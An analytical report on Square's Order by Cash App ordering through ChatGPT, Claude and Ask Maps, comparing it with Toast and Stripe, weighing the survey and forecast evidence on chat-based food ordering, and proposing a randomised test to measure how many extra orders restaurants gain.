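There is a good argument that a shared menu format makes restaurants less dependent on any one assistant. If every assistant reads menus in the same format, a restaurant that dislikes one assistant's terms can leave without wasting the work it did to join. A new assistant can also start taking orders quickly, which gives restaurants more alternatives. UCP makes this especially easy, because an assistant with a valid profile can contact any participating business without registering first.

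But this openness mainly helps assistants, which can approach a restaurant without permission. A restaurant still can't make an assistant show it to anyone, even with a perfect UCP profile, because OpenAI and Anthropic run the directories and their models select which restaurants to mention.

Amazon is an example of how much a platform can decide for itself. It runs the store where customers find services for Alexa+ and chooses what Alexa+ suggests when they haven't named a business. It also sells advertising through Amazon Ads, which launched advertisements that let customers order without leaving the conversation. The pizza chain Papa Johns was the first food partner. An independent pizzeria could still lose an order to a Papa Johns advertisement even if it used the same data format.

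Companies can also support a standard without making it their only interface. Amazon joined UCP's technical council in April, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe, but it also has its own 18-operation interface for food orders. PPC Land (2026) noted that some of the new members had disagreed before about how open this kind of commerce should be. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants Square chose for its launch, don't appear in UCP's August lists of developers and endorsers.

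A company that adopts the standard can still keep the customer's account. UCP allows different wallets, but Google says customers who check out in AI Mode, its AI search, or Gemini, its chatbot, pay with Google Pay using details saved in Google Wallet. The business remains the seller of record there too.

Open standards are therefore likely to make connections cheaper without changing which restaurants the assistants show. They protect a restaurant best when several assistants compete for the same diners, because the restaurant can then leave one and still get orders through the others. If most orders came from a single assistant, a shared data format would do little to protect the restaurant from worse terms.

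Standards could also weaken Square's position. Once Toast and DoorDash can connect to the same assistants just as easily, the connection would no longer give Square much of an advantage. Square would still have the restaurants' menus and Cash App's users.

### Toast and Stripe

Toast is Square's closest competitor. It also runs restaurants' POS systems and sends orders from Ask Maps directly into them. Toast says these orders carry no third-party commission. Diners pay through Toast Local, its ordering app, which stores their payment methods. At launch it couldn't take Google Wallet, while Square accepted Google Pay and Apple Pay.

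Toast also planned to give people who order through Ask Maps $5 to spend on a later order in Toast Local, so Toast, like Block, is using the first order to bring diners into its own app. Food On Demand puts Toast's network at about 180,000 locations, which isn't directly comparable with Square's count of food and beverage customers.

Stripe's Agentic Commerce Suite offers a similar service to a different group of sellers. A business connects its product catalogue to Stripe and selects the AI agents it wants to sell through. Stripe then sends out prices and stock levels and helps with checkout, payment and fraud. The early customers that Gharib names include Etsy, Coach and Ashley Furniture, but no restaurants.

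Stripe gives the agent a payment token that stands in for the customer's saved card. Stripe can limit the token to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time. An agent with permission to spend $40 at one shop couldn't use the token to spend more there or to buy from another shop.

| | Square | Toast | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical seller | Restaurants and cafes, for now | Restaurants | Retail brands and online shops |
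| How sellers join | Automatically for ChatGPT and Claude, with extra steps for Ask Maps | Through Toast's existing system, with "no extra work" | They connect a catalogue and choose the AI agents |
| How customers pay | Card, wallet or Cash App account | Toast Local | Saved payment method, through a limited token |
| Seller's existing system | Square POS | Toast POS | The seller's own order system |

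Stripe asks sellers to choose their AI agents, a step Square skipped for ChatGPT and Claude. Stripe also lets sellers keep their existing order system. Square and Toast tie the service to their own POS, so an owner who changes intermediaries may also have to replace the tills and kitchen screens. An owner who moved from Square to Toast could still take orders in Ask Maps, but customers with a card saved in Cash App would have to enter it again in Toast Local.

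## Whether people order food through AI assistants

Many people ask AI assistants for help with shopping, and some ask where to eat, but it is unknown how many then order a meal. Square hasn't published the number of orders it receives from ChatGPT or Claude, and the launch coverage of similar apps from Starbucks, Grubhub and Sweetgreen gives no order numbers either. OpenAI's attempt to let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT lasted about six months.

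### From a question to an extra order

An office worker who asks ChatGPT which ramen places near her are open has used AI to look for food. If she tells a pollster she would order through ChatGPT, she has stated an intention. If she pays for a bowl through Order by Cash App, she has placed an order. The restaurant has gained an extra order only if she would otherwise have eaten something else, rather than ordered the same bowl from its website.

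Square's launch release reports that more than 42% of consumers use AI tools to help with shopping tasks (Square, 2026). That figure comes from the market research company NielsenIQ and describes people looking and comparing. The next sentence of the release is about purchases, and cites a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that AI shoppers could drive nearly $385 billion in US online spending by 2030. Square gives no figure for restaurants in either case.

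### How many people use AI to look

In a Pew Research Center study of 17 June 2026, 24% of US adults used AI chatbots every day and 49% every week (Food On Demand, 2026). ChatGPT was the most used chatbot and Claude the sixth, so Square's ChatGPT app has a much larger potential audience than its Claude plugin. Pew's percentages include people who use a chatbot only to write emails or do homework.

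Other counts of users have the same limitation. EMARKETER forecast that 152.9 million people in the United States would use AI platforms in 2026. In February, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, and in September it reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

OpenAI has also studied what those users talk about. *ChatGPT will (almost) feed you now*, an April 2026 opinion column in Restaurant Business, reports that the share of ChatGPT conversations in which people sought information rose from 14% in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025. Just over 2% of conversations were about products people could buy, and about 1% were about cooking and recipes. According to the column, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people ask about restaurants, though the number is probably growing.

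NielsenIQ's 42% figure, published on 5 May 2026, measures something closer to commerce. Square describes it as covering tasks "such as product discovery, comparison, and selection", so someone who compared two vacuum cleaners in ChatGPT and bought one in a shop would count. Square doesn't give the sample size, the country or the wording of the question, so it isn't clear whether the 42% had used AI this way once or did so every week.

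Sterling Douglass, chief executive of the restaurant technology company Chowly, told Restaurant Business that chatbots referred 2.5% of visits to his clients' websites in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before. He expected 10% in 2026, which he thought would make AI the second most common source of referrals after Google. The 2025 figure is the most useful one for a restaurant owner because it measures what people did and is specific to restaurants, but it covers only one company's clients and counts website visits rather than orders.

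Douglass's numbers also raise doubts about how much Square's integration adds. Those visitors reached restaurants' own websites from a chatbot in 2025, before Order by Cash App existed. If one of them now orders through the app, the chatbot might have brought in that customer anyway with an ordinary link. A restaurant can therefore gain a lot from ChatGPT but very little from Square's integration with it.

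### Two forecasts of AI shopping

Square quotes a single number from Morgan Stanley's late-2025 forecast, "nearly $385 billion", without a lower estimate or the assumptions behind it. The spending that AI shoppers "drive" may include every purchase that someone researched with an AI assistant. If so, the total could be very large even if hardly anyone ordered through one.

EMARKETER expects online retail sales driven by AI platforms to reach $144.45 billion by 2029. The other forecast, for 2030, is about 2.7 times as high. It's unclear whether both cover the United States and count the same kind of sale, but the two companies probably define AI shopping differently or disagree about how much it will grow. Both totals may also exclude takeaway lunches, since "ecommerce" usually means goods such as clothes and electronics.

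In the same note, EMARKETER, one of the more optimistic forecasters, wrote that agentic commerce "has yet to gain traction", although people were turning to chatbots for research and comparison. It made this judgement in the summer of 2026, when Square launched its app and plugin, and the judgement is compatible with its forecast of rapid growth.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
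| 49% of US adults use chatbots weekly (Pew) | June 2026 | Any use of a chatbot |
| More than 42% of consumers use AI for shopping tasks (NielsenIQ) | May 2026 | Looking |
| Chatbots refer 2.5% of visits to restaurants' websites (Chowly) | 2025 | Looking |
| $144.45 billion in sales by 2029 (EMARKETER) | 2026 | Forecast of purchases |
| Nearly $385 billion in spending by 2030 (Morgan Stanley) | Late 2025 | Forecast of purchases |

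These figures don't measure whether people intend to order food through an assistant, how many have done so, or how many of those orders restaurants would not have received otherwise.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside a chat. In December, the grocery service Instacart became the first app to handle a whole purchase in ChatGPT, including payment. OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout in March 2026 because it didn't produce enough purchases. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said it couldn't give merchants the flexibility they needed, and it shifted to helping people find products while merchants handled the sales.

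Several participating merchants said Instant Checkout hadn't driven sales. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, reported that customers who clicked through to Walmart's website were three times as likely to complete a purchase as those who tried to buy directly in ChatGPT.

Walmart's comparison has an obvious weakness because shoppers weren't randomly assigned to a checkout. People who click through to a website may already be keener to buy, and the products may have differed. The threefold difference also doesn't show how many purchases people made, since it could mean 30 against 10 or 30,000 against 10,000.

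Still, Walmart did better with the extra step, which is evidence against the popular theory that removing any step from an AI purchase increases sales. Shoppers may have wanted to see the familiar page, check the delivery date or add something else to the basket before paying.

This is mildly good news for Square, because Order by Cash App appears to use a checkout hand-off, the arrangement OpenAI moved towards after March. The failure of Instant Checkout therefore isn't direct evidence against it. But the hand-off only helps people who have already chosen something in the chat, and the Walmart figure doesn't show how many do.

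### Other restaurants in ChatGPT

Starbucks and Little Caesars launched ChatGPT apps in mid-April 2026. Customers could describe a mood or upload a photo to get a drink recommendation from Starbucks's beta app. Little Caesars let customers build an order in the conversation, and offered its app throughout the United States and at many of its restaurants in Canada and Mexico. Both chains sent customers to their own apps or websites to pay. Starbucks did this deliberately because its loyalty programme depends on handling the transaction itself.

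Bites, the start-up that launched in the same week, promised to take customers from "pizza near me" to checkout in one conversation. It would connect directly to restaurants' POS systems and use their in-store prices, but it hadn't yet named its first POS partners. OpenAI's current guidelines require most developers to use an external checkout, so Bites may have had to move its payment page outside ChatGPT since then.

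Grubhub followed in June with a much larger selection. Cansler (2026), in *Wonder-owned Grubhub launches ChatGPT ordering integration*, reported that the app covered all 415,000 restaurants in Grubhub's network. People can browse restaurants and menu items in ChatGPT, which then sends them to Grubhub to complete the order. Tapojoy Chatterjee, a vice president at Grubhub and its parent company Wonder, predicted at launch that restaurants would benefit from reaching customers earlier in their decision, but gave no order or sales figures to support this.

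Sweetgreen was taking orders through ChatGPT and Claude by 18 November, according to Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen lets AI assistants toss together guest orders* (2026). Like Starbucks, Sweetgreen handles payment itself.

| Service | Launch | Where the customer pays | Results in the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | September 2025, dropped in March 2026 | In ChatGPT | Merchants said it didn't drive sales |
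| Starbucks | April 2026, as a beta | Starbucks app or website | None |
| Little Caesars | April 2026 | Little Caesars app or website | None |
| Bites | April 2026 | In ChatGPT, according to Bites | None |
| Grubhub | June 2026 | Grubhub | None |
| Order by Cash App | July 2026 | Usually a separate payment page | None |
| Sweetgreen | By mid-November 2026 | Sweetgreen app | None |

Restaurant companies keep launching ChatGPT apps, which shows that they want to be there in case customers start ordering that way. An app is cheap compared with a new restaurant or an advertising campaign, so a chain can build one without expecting many orders. Companies tend to announce impressive numbers, so the lack of published results is evidence that orders are few. That evidence is weak, because companies also have reasons to keep sales by channel private, and Sweetgreen's app is only weeks old.

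### A pizza that never arrived

In *ChatGPT Finds Your Pizza but Loses the Checkout*, PYMNTS journalists describe trying the Starbucks and Little Caesars apps in the month the apps launched. Before ordering, they had to open ChatGPT's directory, search for each brand and switch on its app.

They asked for something low in fat and high in protein. Starbucks suggested a suitable drink, explained the choice, let them pick a size and listed nearby shops. When they selected a shop, a browser opened, followed by the Starbucks app, where they had to log in and pay. The conversation didn't carry over, and the login screen felt to them like starting again. The process took several minutes, compared with seconds in the ordinary Starbucks app.

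The Little Caesars app did worse. The same request produced recipes and suggestions from outside the chain, but nothing from its menu. A second attempt returned one item. The app then asked for a ZIP code, found no restaurants and never reached a checkout.

Only one team ran this test, and it gave both apps the same request for something low in fat, which was a little unfair to a pizza chain. The apps were also new, and they and the models behind them may have improved since April. The test is useful mainly for showing where an order can fail. The testers lost patience with Starbucks at the login screen, after everything in the chat had worked. The Little Caesars app failed earlier because it wasn't good enough at finding a dish and a shop.

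Square's design should avoid some of this, because the search starts from nearby restaurants and the cart carries over to the payment page. Diners still have to add the app first, and anyone without a saved payment method has to enter a card number. Nobody has published a comparable timed test of Order by Cash App.

### What Block has reported

Block's results are the most likely place to find numbers for the integrations. The second quarter ended on 30 June, the day before the launch, so its figures couldn't include orders from the announced service. Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) covers some July events, including the launch of Buzz, a system in which teams and AI agents work together, but its business highlights and Square section don't mention the ChatGPT app or the Claude plugin. In his opening letter, Jack Dorsey refers to agentic commerce in connection with Cash App Tags,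 small payment chips that people can attach to everyday objects.

Block held its earnings call on 5 August, five weeks after the launch (Block, 2026). The executives named Tags, Neighborhoods and Buzz among the products they planned to invest more in. Dolphin Research's *Block (Trans)* (2026), a condensed transcript of the call, contains no figures for the integrations' orders, sales or active sellers, and no analyst questions about them.

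Block did publish usage for Moneybot, its AI assistant for Cash App customers. Moneybot had more than a million weekly engaged accounts, which Block defined as accounts that sent at least one message in the previous seven days. Block could easily produce a similar figure for Order by Cash App. It may have left the figure out because it thought five weeks was too short a period, or because the number was too small to mention.

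Coverage of the third quarter, the first with the integrations running throughout, doesn't give a number for orders through AI assistants either. In *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported for Reuters that Square's gross profit rose 14% from a year earlier. They quote Dorsey calling Neighborhoods a "key driver" of Cash App's growth to 60 million monthly active users in September, but don't mention orders from ChatGPT or Claude.

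Owen Jennings, a senior Block executive, told Reuters that he expected Block to earn revenue directly from AI tools for the first time in the fourth quarter. He probably wasn't referring to restaurant orders, because Square charges its processing fee on every chat order and would have first earned that revenue in July. On the August call, Block's executives had discussed charging for Buzz and for Managerbot, the assistant for sellers, which would fit his description better.

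### Why Square's growth is no guide

Payment volume from food and beverage sellers, Square's fastest-growing group, rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, before the integrations launched, so that growth is not evidence that people use them. Block attributed Square's faster growth in the United States to winning new sellers, keeping existing ones and higher sales at the same businesses. According to Dolphin Research, payment volume in July, the first month of the integrations, grew at about the same rate as in the second quarter.

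Square processed $76.4 billion in the third quarter, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results. That was about 14% more than the $67.2 billion it processed a year earlier. One-tenth of a percentage point of that growth is about $67 million, or 1.7 million orders of $40. To add that much, the integrations would have had to bring in around 18,000 extra orders a day, not counting any that moved from another Square channel.

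If chat ordering brought in 5,000 extra lunches a day, many restaurants would be pleased, but the increase would be too small to notice in Block's accounts. The lack of a visible effect there would therefore not mean that chat ordering had failed.

### Why orders could grow

Half of US adults use a chatbot in a typical week, and Chowly's clients saw the share of visits from chatbots rise about eightfold in a year. Bala Subramaniam, the founder of Bites, told Restaurant Business that attention leads to an intent to buy and then to purchases, so the open question is how much people will buy. His company depends on this being true, but web search and social media did develop in roughly that order.

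Chat also suits some requests that ordinary ordering apps handle badly. Someone who has to feed nine colleagues, two of them vegetarian, for under $150 can type that in one sentence. In a delivery app, they would have to open several menus and add up the prices. Little Caesars similarly suggested that people planning a party could ask its app how much food to order.

Once a diner has added the app, ordering takes little effort for the diner or the restaurant. Restaurants that Square enrolled don't have to do anything, and diners with a card saved in Cash App can pay for a second order faster than for the first. In Ask Maps, diners don't have to add an app.

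Better models should also help without any work by restaurants. Some of the failures in the PYMNTS test, such as returning recipes instead of dishes from the Little Caesars menu, look like the assistant misunderstood the request or the app failed to find a match. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own strong reasons to fix the misunderstandings, which would also improve Square's service. But a better model still can't show diners their Starbucks loyalty balance or fill in allergens that the restaurant never entered.

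### Why people may keep their usual apps

Most food orders don't take much thought. A regular Starbucks customer opens the app and sees their preferences, loyalty points and a button to order the same drink again, while a chat starts with an empty text box. PYMNTS describes ordinary app ordering as a "three-tap experience", and a better model won't make typing a sentence faster than three taps.

In a related objection, Restaurant Business argues that adding the Little Caesars app to ChatGPT makes sense only for someone who uses both heavily, has settled on Little Caesars and still can't decide what to order, which "can't be a very large overlap". By contrast, asking ChatGPT for the best pizza in Toledo makes sense for someone who doesn't know where to eat. The column suggests that chains would do better to put a chat box in their own apps and websites. Shipley Do-Nuts has done so, and customers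 can ask how many doughnuts a group needs and have them added to the cart.

The column also compares the ChatGPT apps to the virtual restaurants that Wendy's, Chipotle and others opened in the metaverse in 2021 and 2022, which few people now remember. The comparison is a bit unfair, because hardly anyone used the metaverse and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week. But the metaverse restaurants do show that chains will follow a fashion without much evidence that customers want it.

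These objections apply only partly to Square. Its service covers many restaurants, so it can answer the question about the best pizza in Toledo, which the column considers the useful one. Independent cafes also rarely have an app with stored favourites for the chat to compete with, but their customers may have DoorDash or Uber Eats, which remember their address and last order. Square's list also leaves out every restaurant that uses another POS, so the best pizza it finds may not be the best in the city.

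The set-up steps may matter more than any of this, because losses at each step multiply. Of 100,000 US adults, about 49,000 use a chatbot in a given week. To place an order, they have to ask about somewhere to eat, have the app and get the assistant to use it, find a meal they want, and pay. If 10% got through each of these four steps, about five people would order that week. If 30% did, about 400 would. Nobody outside the companies knows the real percentages, and a plausible error in them changes the result 80-fold, so the size of ChatGPT's audience is a very poor guide to the number of orders.

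Habit is more likely to keep people from using an AI assistant for repeat orders than for orders from unfamiliar restaurants. A person who gets the same sandwich every Tuesday has no reason to discuss it with Claude, but a visitor to a new city might want help choosing a restaurant. If people use the service this way, a typical restaurant would receive few chat orders, but an unusually large share of them would come from people who wouldn't otherwise have found it. Those orders are also worth the most to the restaurant, so even a small number could be useful.

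### How Square could count extra orders

Settling the argument would require knowing how many additional orders a restaurant receives because it is listed in ChatGPT and Claude. Square's source tags can't show this because they also count orders from regulars who would have bought anyway.

Square is in a good position to measure how many orders the integrations add, because it controls which restaurants are listed. It could leave out some restaurants, chosen at random, for a few months and compare their total orders with those of the listed restaurants. The totals would have to include orders from the counter, the website and the delivery apps. If listed restaurants took 1,010 orders for every 1,000 at unlisted ones, the listing would have added about 1%. If 20 of those 1,010 orders came through AI assistants, half of the assistant orders would be new. An owner needs that share to work out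 the gain per order.

Choosing individual restaurants at random could make the service look better than it is. When Square removes a noodle shop from the results, ChatGPT may send its customers to a listed noodle shop next door, which then gains the order the unlisted shop loses. Square could avoid most of this by listing or removing all the restaurants in a town together. Restaurants in the listed towns might still take customers from competitors that don't use Square, but those are real extra orders for the Square sellers.

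The test also has to be large. As a rough rule, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, Square would need this many restaurants in each group:

N ≈ 16 × (v / d)²

v is how much a restaurant's weekly orders normally vary, and d is the change Square wants to detect, both as percentages. Suppose a restaurant takes 700 orders a week and v is 15%. To detect a rise of 1%, or seven orders a week, Square would need about 3,600 restaurants in each group. It could probably manage that. To detect a rise of 0.1%, less than one order a week, it would need about 360,000 in each group, more than its 450,000 food and beverage customers could fill. A longer test would smooth out some of the variation and need fewer restaurants, while switching whole towns would need more.

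Repeat orders would be quicker and cheaper to measure. Square could publish the share of people who order through an assistant again within a month of their first order. A high share would suggest that chat ordering can compete with the apps people already have, while a low share would suggest that most people tried it out of curiosity. The figure wouldn't show whether restaurants gained orders, because it would also include regulars who switched from a restaurant's website to Claude.
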